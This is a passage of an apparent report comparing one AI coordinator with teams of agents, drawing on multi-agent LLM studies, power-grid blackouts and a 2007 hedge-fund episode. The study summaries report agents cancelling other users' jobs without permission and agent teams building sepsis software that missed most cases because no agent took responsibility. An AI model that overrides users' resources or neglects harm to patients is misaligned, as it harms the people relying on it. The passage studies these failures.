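The two-road experiment had no dispatcher to compare with its 50 separate drivers. Other researchers have made this comparison by giving the same work to one coordinator and to a team of agents. The teams mostly consist of copies of one AI model, so the results compare one coordinator with agents that share a model. They provide little evidence about 20 unrelated controllers like the ones the city had before.

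### One coordinator and a team on the same resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, using up to five models. In each scenario, several users wanted different things from one limited resource. Either a single coordinator served them all, or each user had a separate agent. In some teams, the agents could message one another. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times with each arrangement.

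In 25 of the scenarios, between four and 16 users each left a queue of jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. In one case, four users had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and the budget was 100 million. The users' messages made it fairly clear which jobs mattered most. One user needed results for an executive review on Monday, while another said that Friday would be fine. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable total:

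| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team that could exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

Coordinators also did better when four users each wanted a repair included in a software release and there was too little testing capacity for all four. They achieved 92 to 93% of the best possible value, compared with 78 to 81% for teams that could exchange messages. In another setting, groups ordered a meal or booked a trip together, and one user had made a specific request, such as having only side dishes to save the group money. A single Opus 5 coordinator honoured the request 88% of the time, compared with 44% for a team of Opus 5 agents.

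The fourth setting, a medical clinic with no free appointments, shows most clearly the advantage of seeing all the information. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move someone's routine appointment and find that person another. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls only to move next week's blood test. His daughter calls a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put her father on an antibiotic. Together, these facts mean that he needs the test today. When facts were split between calls like this, the model GPT-5.6-sol succeeded with 93% of urgent patients as a coordinator and 57% as a team. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, it succeeded with 97% as a coordinator and 93% as a team.

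### Why the teams did worse

In the computing budget experiment, many agents took no action. In teams of four running Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took at least one action, compared with 10% in teams of 16, or fewer than two agents per team. Larger teams also tended to spend more of the budget on jobs that never finished. Each agent could see that the budget would run out, but no agent was responsible for deciding whose jobs to drop.

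Some agents made that decision anyway. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or scaled down other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Taking charge by force therefore seems to have helped the group at the expense of the users who lost their jobs. (An AI model judged whether the owner had agreed, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human ones.)

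In the group orders, one agent placed the order for everyone. Someone had sent that agent the user's request in at least 94% of the orders it placed, but the request was in the text the agent was working from in only 47 to 67% of cases, because agents could check out before reading their messages.

Better communication would not have prevented every failure. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's clinic team failed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the morning. The agents often booked these patients for a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment. Opus 5's clinic teams succeeded more often when they could not exchange messages (81% against 69.5%), though these silent teams could still read notes on the patients' shared records.

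### How the teams caught up

Paliskara and colleagues then also told the clinic agents to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering an alternative, to act on facts about a patient even if someone else supplied them, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5's teams, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. For Sonnet 5's teams, it rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for the coordinator.

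The coordinator never received these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team would beat an equally well-instructed coordinator. The original comparison, however, was biased towards coordinators, because the researchers developing the clinic scenarios kept those in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% success. Both results are better evidence about how much instructions matter than about which arrangement is best.

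For the software release, the most useful information was which repairs mattered most to the release manager. When the researchers gave agents this ranking, Opus 5's teams averaged about 96% of the best plan without anyone in charge, and Sonnet 5's teams averaged about 83%. When the researchers also told agents to drop the lowest-ranked repair immediately, Sonnet 5's average rose to 98%, but Opus 5's fell to about 81%. These averages rest on only four or five runs per scenario, but they suggest that an operator would have to retest its instructions whenever it changed the model.

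Adding a leader had mixed effects. In the computing-budget task, an extra agent with no jobs of its own improved results for every team size, even when it could only give advice. In the hardest software scenario, a leader without guidance cut the score of Opus 5's teams from 65% to 38%. In the group-order task, the researchers reran failed episodes. When only a designated leader could check out, 47% of Opus 5's failed episodes succeeded, hardly more than the 46% that succeeded on a plain rerun. With a simple software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded.

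The city could therefore get some of the benefits of a coordinator while keeping its 20 controllers. It could give them all one list of priorities for a power shortage, with drinking water ahead of car charging, and have the shared platform reject commands based on unread warnings. The list would also be a new common cause of failure, because a mistake in it would misdirect every controller that used it, though the pumps would still have their float switches.

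### What "17 times the errors" means

A larger study seems at first to favour central control even more strongly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested five arrangements of agents on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. It used nine models from three companies, for 260 configurations in all. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so each agent in a team had less.

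Researchers estimated that, relative to a single agent, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, agents that debated one another 7.8 times, and agents under a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, so they do not mean that independent agents got 17 times as many tasks wrong.

A simpler measure compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

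A = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single),

where P is the share of tasks completed. On average, a single agent completed 46.6% of its tasks, independent agents 37.0%, and agents under a coordinator 46.3%. The ratio is therefore 0.630 / 0.534, or 1.18, for independent agents and 0.537 / 0.534, or 1.01, for coordinated ones. Agents that debated completed 47.7%, which gives a ratio of 0.98. By this measure, independent agents did somewhat worse than the others, and it made little difference whether the rest had a coordinator.

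The independent agents were also at an unusual disadvantage because the program that collected their answers only joined them together, without comparing them or taking a vote. The result is therefore not evidence against redundant systems that vote, such as the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where voting removed most failures.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well an arrangement would do. It explained about 37% of the variation in success on configurations held back for testing, or 41% with a different measure of the AI models' ability. A simpler version, using only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. Sixteen more terms, many describing how the agents coordinated, added about one percentage point. Error amplification had no significant effect once the model included the other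 measures. The full model was better at ranking arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-out configurations.

The type of task mattered far more than the average results suggest. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because its agents could research company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, a coordinator lowered the success rate from 57% to 28%. Every other kind of team also did worse than a single agent on that task. Results also differ between studies, and *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) calls the direct evidence on hierarchy in such teams contradictory.

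Under unified control, the city would still have to choose whether one AI sends every command itself or delegates the pumps, buses and batteries to subordinate agents. The planning results suggest that delegation may work badly for tightly linked decisions, such as the order in which to close roads, move buses and open gates during a flood.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

Delegation can also make a system less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The manager divided up the work and gave each programmer one part, so the team already had a central coordinator, though one that didn't do all the work itself.

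In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated no one else, the total would be 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. Since no program could meet both goals, the agents had to choose how far to miss each one.

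Teams put more weight on cost than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's behavior on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behavior on another.

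To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, or tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher on safety than teams, but only about 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The behaviours explained 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each programmer completed the assigned part and left the safety of the whole to others. The explanation fitted the recommender task less well.

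The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the code. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably solve the problem, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety. If the city's AI delegates to 20 subordinate agents, it may similarly need one agent to test the combined effect of their commands. That agent would need its own model and data to be an independent check.

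### When the coordinator is the faulty part

None of the coordinators in the experiments so far was deliberately made faulty. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in six existing systems, using the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks included programming, arithmetic and translation. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat ones, where all the agents talk to one another, and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next.

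The researchers attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a top agent that saw several versions of the answer and could reject a bad one. But the faulty agent in these tests was always one that did the work, such as a programmer or a debater, and never the one at the top. The result therefore shows that a sound coordinator can often catch a subordinate's mistake.

In a smaller programming test, Huang and colleagues moved the fault to an agent that gave instructions. A system called Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. The Camel assistant had trouble recognising bad instructions because its role was to follow instructions. The differences are modest. The researchers also classed Camel as flat and MetaGPT as a chain, so they did not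 test a faulty leader in any system they called hierarchical.

A sound coordinator can also fail because it loses its information. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AI teams more than 29,000 times and interfered with messages between agents in most of the runs. With these faults, teams under a supervisor completed 3.2% of their tasks and chains of agents 3.3%, while flat teams completed 53.0%. The flat design had an extra route that carried a worker's evidence straight to the agent making the decision, and nearly all of its advantage came in runs where the fault left this route intact. A central controller with two separate data links might therefore do just as well, as long as one fault could not cut both.

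Incomplete messages were harder to notice than missing ones. Of the failures with full records, 21% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, but this rose to 76% when part of a message was missing. Similarly, a city AI might notice at once that the flood sensors have stopped reporting, but act on a report that covers only half of them. Zhou and colleagues excluded faults in the controller's first instruction because such a fault can stop the team from starting.

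*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examines failures in four systems in which GPT-4o directed other agents. People who classified the failures by hand blamed the coordinator more often than the other agents in all four systems, and 79% of the time in the worst one. Some of these failures probably began with the other agents, whose errors the coordinator also had to handle.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 1,702 records of coordination failures and attributes 1,379 of them to a moderator or hierarchy. That label covers several problems. In 856 records, the group drifted or kept changing its position, which the leader may not have caused. In 348, oversight between rounds was weak, and in 219, the final choice was wrong even though the agents had provided useful information.

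A weak coordinator may do less damage than these counts suggest. When Kim, Gu and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models on web research, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with the opposite mix, for all three companies' models. But capable workers can sometimes correct a coordinator's bad plan, whereas pumps that only execute commands cannot.

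### What average scores can miss

Even a large experiment is unlikely to catch a rare failure. *Worse Together* has 77 scenarios with 20 runs each, which gives about 1,540 coordinator runs for a model tested in all of them. If a coordinator made a mistake that ruined everything for every user once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,540 runs would be 1 − 0.9999^1,540, or about 14%. If it appeared once and that run scored zero, the average would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If each run stood for a day in the city, the same failure would happen about once every 27 years.

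An average also doesn't show whether the losses fall on the same nights. A coordinator that averages 64% of the best result might achieve 64% every night, or it might achieve 100% on 64 nights out of 100 and nothing on the other 36, when its users would need a fallback.

Srinivasan and colleagues partly measured this by reporting the 10th percentile of about 30 runs, roughly the third-worst run, as well as the average. Their combined remedy also worked at that level for the sepsis software, which is encouraging, but this is only evidence about failures that happen one time in ten.

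Paliskara and colleagues also excluded runs in which the company providing the AI model repeatedly failed to respond, which was reasonable because they wanted to measure coordination. On the computing budget, this removed 101 of the 500 runs by Opus 5 teams that could exchange messages. The excluded runs are among those that would matter most to a city. An outage of the shared platform could stop some members of a team and leave others working, whereas a city with one AI could lose all its commands at once.

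Each test also covered only a short job, such as one simulated night or morning, and then reset. A city's controller would run for years while sensors aged, software changed and staff forgot how to use the old equipment. None of the experiments removed a working coordinator halfway through a task to see what the remaining agents would do, or tested a coordinator that had received malicious input. The city could test the removal of a coordinator by cutting off its AI during a simulated storm and counting how many of the 20 systems still worked an hour later.

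## Power grids: blackouts and automated control

Power grids have combined central and local control for decades, and official investigators have reconstructed their worst failures almost second by second. No AI controlled any of these grids. In some failures, human operators in several control centres lacked a shared understanding of what was happening. In others, thousands of devices followed the same rule at the same moment without anyone commanding them to.

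### How operators and devices control a grid

A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. Staff in a control centre plan how much each power station will produce, a task called *dispatch*, and software there keeps adjusting some of the generators to correct small mismatches. A surplus of power makes the grid's frequency rise above its normal value, 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, and a shortage makes it fall. Voltage differs from place to place, so generators and other equipment have to control it locally by supplying or absorbing *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing more of it lowers the voltage. Protective relays at each line and power station also measure local conditions and, if the readings are dangerous, disconnect the equipment within a fraction of a second, without waiting for the control centre.

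Dispatch is a modest form of unified control, since one centre issues commands to many power stations, and a relay is an independent check on it. Operators also follow a rule called N-1, which requires them to run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single line or power station. In 2003, North American operators had at most 30 minutes after such a loss to get the grid ready to survive another, which they could do only if they knew what they had lost.

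### Ohio, August 2003: operators without alarms

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *August 14th Blackout*, traced the failure to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran one of about 140 control areas in North America.

At 14:14, the program that raised alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an event, and nothing warned the operators that it had stopped. The server running it failed at 14:41, and the server's software moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. As on Ariane 5, a second machine did not protect against a fault in software that both machines ran.

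Both servers automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the first one by 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not tell the operators about it or check that the alarms worked, and the alarm program was still frozen. Three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. After the first loss, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, but the operators did not act because they did not know the line was out. The cascade that spread beyond Ohio began at about 16:06.

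Other organisations had information that FirstEnergy's operators lacked, because FirstEnergy's computers kept sending them correct measurements. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability across 37 control areas, also received signals of the disconnections, but its staff had to look up which line each signal referred to, and they missed the disconnections.

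Software that could have warned MISO of the danger was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs to fix a problem, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. When colleagues restarted the runs, the software could not match its model to the measurements, because the model still included a line that had disconnected at 14:02. The line was in an area overseen by another organisation, PJM, and nobody had linked the line's status to MISO's model. A MISO operator wrongly believed the line was working and did not phone PJM to check until about 15:30.

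A single control centre with all of these measurements would have been much more likely to notice the loss of three lines in 36 minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also noted that MISO had less authority over its members than PJM had, and that in New York and New England one organisation both operated the grid and oversaw its reliability. These points favour more central control, but MISO was already a central overseer, and a forgotten switch and a missing data link disabled its main tool for nearly four hours. If the same faults had disabled the only control centre in the region, there would have been no neighbour with separate instruments to phone and report the trouble, as happened with FirstEnergy, although FirstEnergy ignored the reports.

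### Europe, November 2006: separate operators with different information

The European grid split into three parts on the evening of 4 November 2006, and more than 15 million households lost power. The trouble began with a planned shutdown of a double high-voltage line, which E.ON Netz, a German grid operator, had arranged with its neighbours RWE and TenneT for the early hours of 5 November. A shipyard then asked for the shutdown to start three hours earlier, according to EPRG (2024), an energy policy research group at Cambridge University. E.ON agreed provisionally but did not update the forecast it shared with other operators, and it told RWE and TenneT about the new time only at 7 p.m. on 4 November.

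At 9.30 p.m., E.ON's staff judged that the grid would be secure without the line, but they did not run the N-1 calculation. A later analysis found that it would not be secure. RWE did run the calculation for its own area and found high but safe loads. E.ON switched off the line at 9.38, and the power moved to other routes, including a line between an E.ON substation and an RWE one. E.ON's dispatchers did not know that the relays at the two ends of that line had different settings. According to UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the flow was so close to the setting at RWE's end that a small increase disconnected the line. Other lines then disconnected too quickly for anyone to intervene.

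UCTE, then the association of continental grid operators, found similar gaps in information after the split. Western Europe was short of power, and many small generators worsened the shortage by disconnecting when the frequency fell. In the north-east, which had too much power, wind turbines and other generators reconnected with no one controlling them. Most grid operators had no live data on these generators. Some local network companies also began to reconnect customers without knowing the state of the wider grid.

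Even so, each area's automatic defences worked without a central controller. Relays cut off enough customers in the west to help restore the frequency within about 20 minutes, and operators rejoined the three areas after 38 minutes. UCTE credited the operators' "decentralized responsibilities" with helping to avoid a blackout across the continent. UCTE was not a neutral judge, because its members were those same operators and its investigators relied on the operators' information without auditing it. But its account of the recovery shows that separate areas can contain a failure that began in one of them.

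UCTE recommended joint training, more control over generators and a platform on which every operator could see the state of the whole grid in real time. It did not recommend a single operator, so commands would still come from separate centres. The platform would give operators much of the information that a unified controller would have, without letting one mistaken command reach every country.

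### German solar panels and the 50.2-hertz rule

More oversight would have helped in both of those cases. Germany faced a different danger because engineers had given the same instruction to a very large number of solar inverters, which convert the panels' output into a form the grid can use. Many older inverters were set to switch off if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was reasonable when there were few of them, because a high frequency means that the grid has too much power. But as the number of panels grew, switching them all off at once could turn a small surplus into a severe shortage.

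The rule affected about 400,000 installations. If they averaged 30 kilowatts, 100,000 of them shutting down at full output would remove 3 gigawatts, the largest sudden loss that the continental grid is designed to withstand. Germany began a programme to change the installations' settings in 2012, and about half had the new ones by August 2014 (pv magazine, 2014).

No controller or shared platform linked these inverters. Their situation was closest to a shared model, because every device measured nearly the same frequency and applied the same rule to it. Because the inverters were not linked, engineers had to change the settings one installation at a time over several years. A company with remote control of the whole fleet might have changed them in a day, but the same remote access could spread a wrong setting just as quickly. Researchers have simulated attackers using household devices in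 this way.

Newer inverters reduce their output in stages as the frequency rises. Once the first reductions have removed the surplus, the frequency stops rising and the remaining panels can keep working. Clean Energy Wire reports that this staged response has been mandatory across Europe since 2018 and has helped to stabilise the grid on some occasions.

Germany had a related problem at 49.5 hertz. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), warned that generators totaling 27 gigawatts of capacity would shut down automatically at that frequency, and proposed changing the settings of about 21,000 plants. The low-frequency problem was more dangerous in one respect, because a low frequency means that the grid is already short of power, so every generator that shuts down makes the shortage worse. *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security*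 (2014), from ENTSO-E, the association that succeeded UCTE, found that several countries had many small generators whose settings did not match the limits of the main grid.

### Virginia's data centres

Northern Virginia has a similar problem with customers instead of generators. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Relays disconnected the line, and automatic equipment then tried several times to reconnect it, in case the fault had cleared. The original fault and the reconnection attempts caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. During this sequence, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts in total dropped off the grid.

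NERC, which sets North American grid reliability standards, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that the data centres had switched themselves to backup power. The grid's relays had worked correctly and had not disconnected any of them. Many of the data centres counted voltage dips, typically switching to backup after three in one minute and staying there until someone reconnected them by hand. When the third dip came, about 16 seconds after the first, some 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours.

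Each data centre's settings protected its own computers, as their designers intended, but together the data centres removed a large city's worth of demand from the grid. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that companies copied their power designs from campus to campus, which created "correlated tripping". Savalia adds that nobody had coordinated the counting rule with the grid's normal practice of reconnecting lines automatically.

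The 2024 event did little harm. Frequency rose to only 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back down. But on 22 July 2026, another fault in northern Virginia caused a loss of about 3,800 megawatts of demand, the largest that PJM had experienced. The first data centres to disconnect had been drawing 2,970 megawatts. Their disconnection raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM's control centre reduced generation and brought the imbalance within its limit in nine minutes, out of the 30 allowed.

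Six days before that event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered NERC to write binding standards for large computing loads, with the first due by 31 December 2026. The first standards will not yet specify how large a disturbance a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects requirements on that in 2027. PJM also notes that many wind and solar plants used to disconnect too readily for the same reason.

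### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found no single root cause. It concluded that high voltage had made generators disconnect one after another, a sequence that had never before caused a blackout in Europe.

In the half hour before the collapse, operators calmed two episodes of swings in power and voltage across the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage. From 12:32, several large solar and wind plants reduced their output, and the voltage rose further. A transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts was lost near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts in several provinces over the next two seconds. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current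 lines to France. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the total loss of generation at more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds.

Only some of the weaknesses involved identical settings:

| Weakness | Did it come from a uniform setting? |
|---|---|
| Solar and wind plants absorbed less reactive power whenever their output fell | Yes, most plants ran in the same mode |
| Spain let voltage rise almost to the level at which plants could disconnect | Yes, it was a national limit |
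| Rooftop solar panels disconnected on high voltage | Possibly, but data are incomplete |
| Larger plants disconnected too early | No, their settings departed from the common requirement |
| Some conventional power stations gave too little voltage support | No, performance varied between plants |
| Operators connected voltage-lowering equipment by hand | No, the problem was speed |

Solar and wind plants used a mode called fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to output. For example, a plant that produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power will absorb only 10 units if its output falls to 50 megawatts. If the voltage is already high, absorbing less pushes it higher. When many plants in this mode reduce output together, for instance because prices change, they all push the voltage the same way. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute,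 noted that Spain had for many years required plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this ability.

Spain's voltage limit added to the danger. The usual European upper limit for this part of the grid is 420 kilovolts, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 at times. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so some had no margin above the Spanish limit.

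Uneven behaviour also weakened the grid. Some plants disconnected at voltages they were required to withstand, or disconnected instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. Several large conventional stations absorbed the expected amount of reactive power less than 75% of the time, and faced no financial penalty. At 12:32, Spain was using only about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect them by hand.

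The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because engineers had built them mainly for shortages of generation and falling frequency. The defences shared that assumption, just as both of Ariane 5's units inherited the same assumed flight path. According to POWER Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade, but that adding heavy spinning machinery to steady the frequency would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

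The blackout is good evidence for faster automatic control but weaker evidence for central control. The panel recommended that generators respond to voltage themselves and that grid operators automate the reactors. Neither change needs one controller for the whole grid. A central AI might have connected the reactors in time, but it would have had no live data on most rooftop panels.

### When different settings help and when they hurt

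Germany's inverters were dangerous because they all had the same threshold. In Spain, some plants were dangerous because their thresholds differed, since each plant that disconnected at high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power and pushed the voltage higher for those still connected. An inverter that reduces its output at high frequency has the opposite effect, because it helps bring the frequency back down for the others.

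Suppose ten plants are running at 434 kilovolts, and the voltage rises by 1 kilovolt each time one of them disconnects. If all ten are set to disconnect at 440, a disturbance that raises the voltage to 435 disconnects none of them. If their thresholds are instead 435, 436, 437 and so on up to 444, the average threshold is almost the same, but that disturbance disconnects all ten. The first plant disconnects at 435, which raises the voltage to 436 and disconnects the second, and so on through the tenth. A disturbance to 440 would disconnect all ten plants in either case.

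A city that wants diverse controllers therefore has to consider how they affect one another. Different thresholds are useful for cutting water or power demand in stages, because each cut eases the shortage. They are much less useful for pumps draining the same flood, because each pump that shuts down leaves more water for the rest. Those pumps are safer if they can all withstand more than the worst expected flood.

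### What a random delay does

Varying the timing is often simpler than varying the thresholds. A British rule, for example, makes car chargers wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before responding. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each receive a signal to start at midnight and there is no delay, demand jumps by 700 megawatts almost at once. If the delays are spread evenly over the ten minutes, demand rises by about 1.2 megawatts a second and is only 70 megawatts higher after the first minute. Demand still rises by 700 megawatts in the end, so the rule helps only if other equipment can adjust during those ten minutes.

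The delay can also limit the damage from a mistaken command. Suppose a central controller tells all the chargers to start during a shortage, and an operator notices after one minute. If the operator can cancel the starts still waiting, the mistake adds 70 megawatts of demand instead of 700. This protection is lost if the faulty program that sends the command also sets the delay, which is a reason to build the delay into each charger.

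Random delays of this length would be useless for relays, which have to clear a fault within milliseconds. But the delays could help after the emergency. If the 1,260 megawatts of data-centre demand that left Virginia's grid in 2024 had returned all at once, operators would have faced a second shock. If it had returned evenly over ten minutes, it would have added 2.1 megawatts a second. NERC recommended that grid operators agree with large customers on limits on how fast demand returns.

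### Relays as independent checks

A relay protects equipment even when the control centre makes a mistake or does nothing. FirstEnergy's relays disconnected lines that were touching trees while its operators had no working alarms, and Virginia's relays cleared all six faults. If an AI controller sent far too much power down one line, a relay with its own sensor could still disconnect the line before it was badly damaged. The float switch protects the city's pumps in the same way.

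But a relay protects only its own equipment. Disconnecting an overloaded line moves its power to other lines, and their relays may then disconnect them too, as happened in Germany in 2006. So relays can't reliably prevent a blackout after a bad central command, but they make it more likely that engineers will have undamaged equipment when they restore the grid. After the Iberian collapse, Spain had its whole transmission network working again by about 4 a.m. the next day.

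A city might want its AI to adjust the relays' settings, because the right settings can depend on which lines are in service. The relays would then remain independent checks only if they had outer limits that the AI could not change.

### Blackouts that never happened

It would be a mistake to compare central and separate control by counting famous blackouts, because the count leaves out the blackouts that each prevented. Investigators write reports on blackouts, but not on the times a dispatcher notices a problem and prevents one. If central oversight stopped 99 out of 100 developing cascades, the public record would contain only the one failure. It would also leave out the faults that local controls contained. PJM's recovery in July 2026 is on record only because the loss of demand was so large.

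Simulations partly make up for this, because investigators can rerun the day's events with one fact changed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that if one Ohio generating unit had kept running, the grid could have lost the first of the three lines and still withstood any other single loss without a dangerous overload. But simulations need data that is often missing. pv magazine reports that local network companies in Spain and Portugal had no actual output figures for generators below 1 megawatt, and that several plant owners had no fault records. The panel could not determine why some plants disconnected.

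None of these investigations examined a unified AI controller, so they cannot show how often one would fail. They show the conditions it would face, including missing measurements, outdated models of the grid, and devices that respond in ways their owners never reported. An AI would act much faster than the operators in Ohio did, which would help if its information was right but leave less time to correct errors if it was wrong.

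### What AI does in control rooms in 2026

Most documented uses of AI by grid companies are forecasting, inspection and advice. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists forecasting demand and weather, managing trees near power lines, and coordinating customers' devices. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, is working with Google on forecasting. The New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone data on vegetation, which might catch overgrown trees like those that disconnected FirstEnergy's lines.

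AI controls grid equipment most directly in pools of home batteries and car chargers that follow commands from a central platform. Control centres have also sent automatic commands to power stations for decades, but conventional software can do this with fixed rules. Decisions based on the same AI forecast can share its errors, even if a human operator approves each one. If the forecast understates the evening's demand by 5%, all those decisions will schedule too little power.

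The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for control rooms through its Genesis Mission programme. Larson reports that the programme also pays for AI to speed up the studies needed before a new power plant or large customer can connect. Tools that support operators leave people in command, but tools that manage operations could do anything from putting a suggestion on a screen to sending a direct instruction to a generator. The equipment industry presents AI as an addition to conventional controls. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026) reports the view of Mark Robens of Siemens Energy that AI in power plants depends on trusted control and cybersecurity. Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such control systems, though the view agrees with what engineers learned from aircraft and chemical plants.

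Regulators are still finding out what AI utilities have installed. The standards that FERC ordered in July 2026 cover data centres as customers of the grid, but not AI that helps to run it. On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The commission warned of a growing dependency on systems that are prone to invented answers, wrong settings, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Its definition of AI covers predictions, recommendations and decisions, so utilities must report programs that only forecast demand as well as those that open a switch by themselves.

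## Financial markets: trading failures and simulations

Trading firms automated much of their work well before language models existed. Three of their failures show different ways many trades can go wrong at once. In August 2007, funds with similar strategies lost money together. On 6 May 2010, separate programs reacted to one another until buyers almost disappeared. Only the third, in August 2012, was the failure of a single controller, one firm's faulty order router, which sent millions of unintended orders.

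### August 2007: funds that held the same shares

In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that had made steady profits for years suffered record losses. Almost all of them were *quantitative* funds, which use statistical models to choose shares. Many also aimed to be market-neutral. They bought some shares and sold an equal amount of others short (borrowing shares to sell, in the hope of buying them back more cheaply), so that gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

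*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) dates the quantitative funds' losses to 7, 8 and 9 August, and finds that the wider market moved little on the first two of those days. Share prices partly reversed on the 10th. Press reports the following week put some funds' losses for the month at 5% to 30%. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, such moves would practically never happen, so his remark is better evidence that the risk models were wrong than that the funds were unlucky.

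Khandani and Lo's explanation is that the owner of one or more large quantitative portfolios sold them off quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. The sales lowered the prices of shares that such funds tended to own and raised the prices of those they had shorted. Other funds then lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. The funds whose portfolios most resembled the first seller's lost the most.

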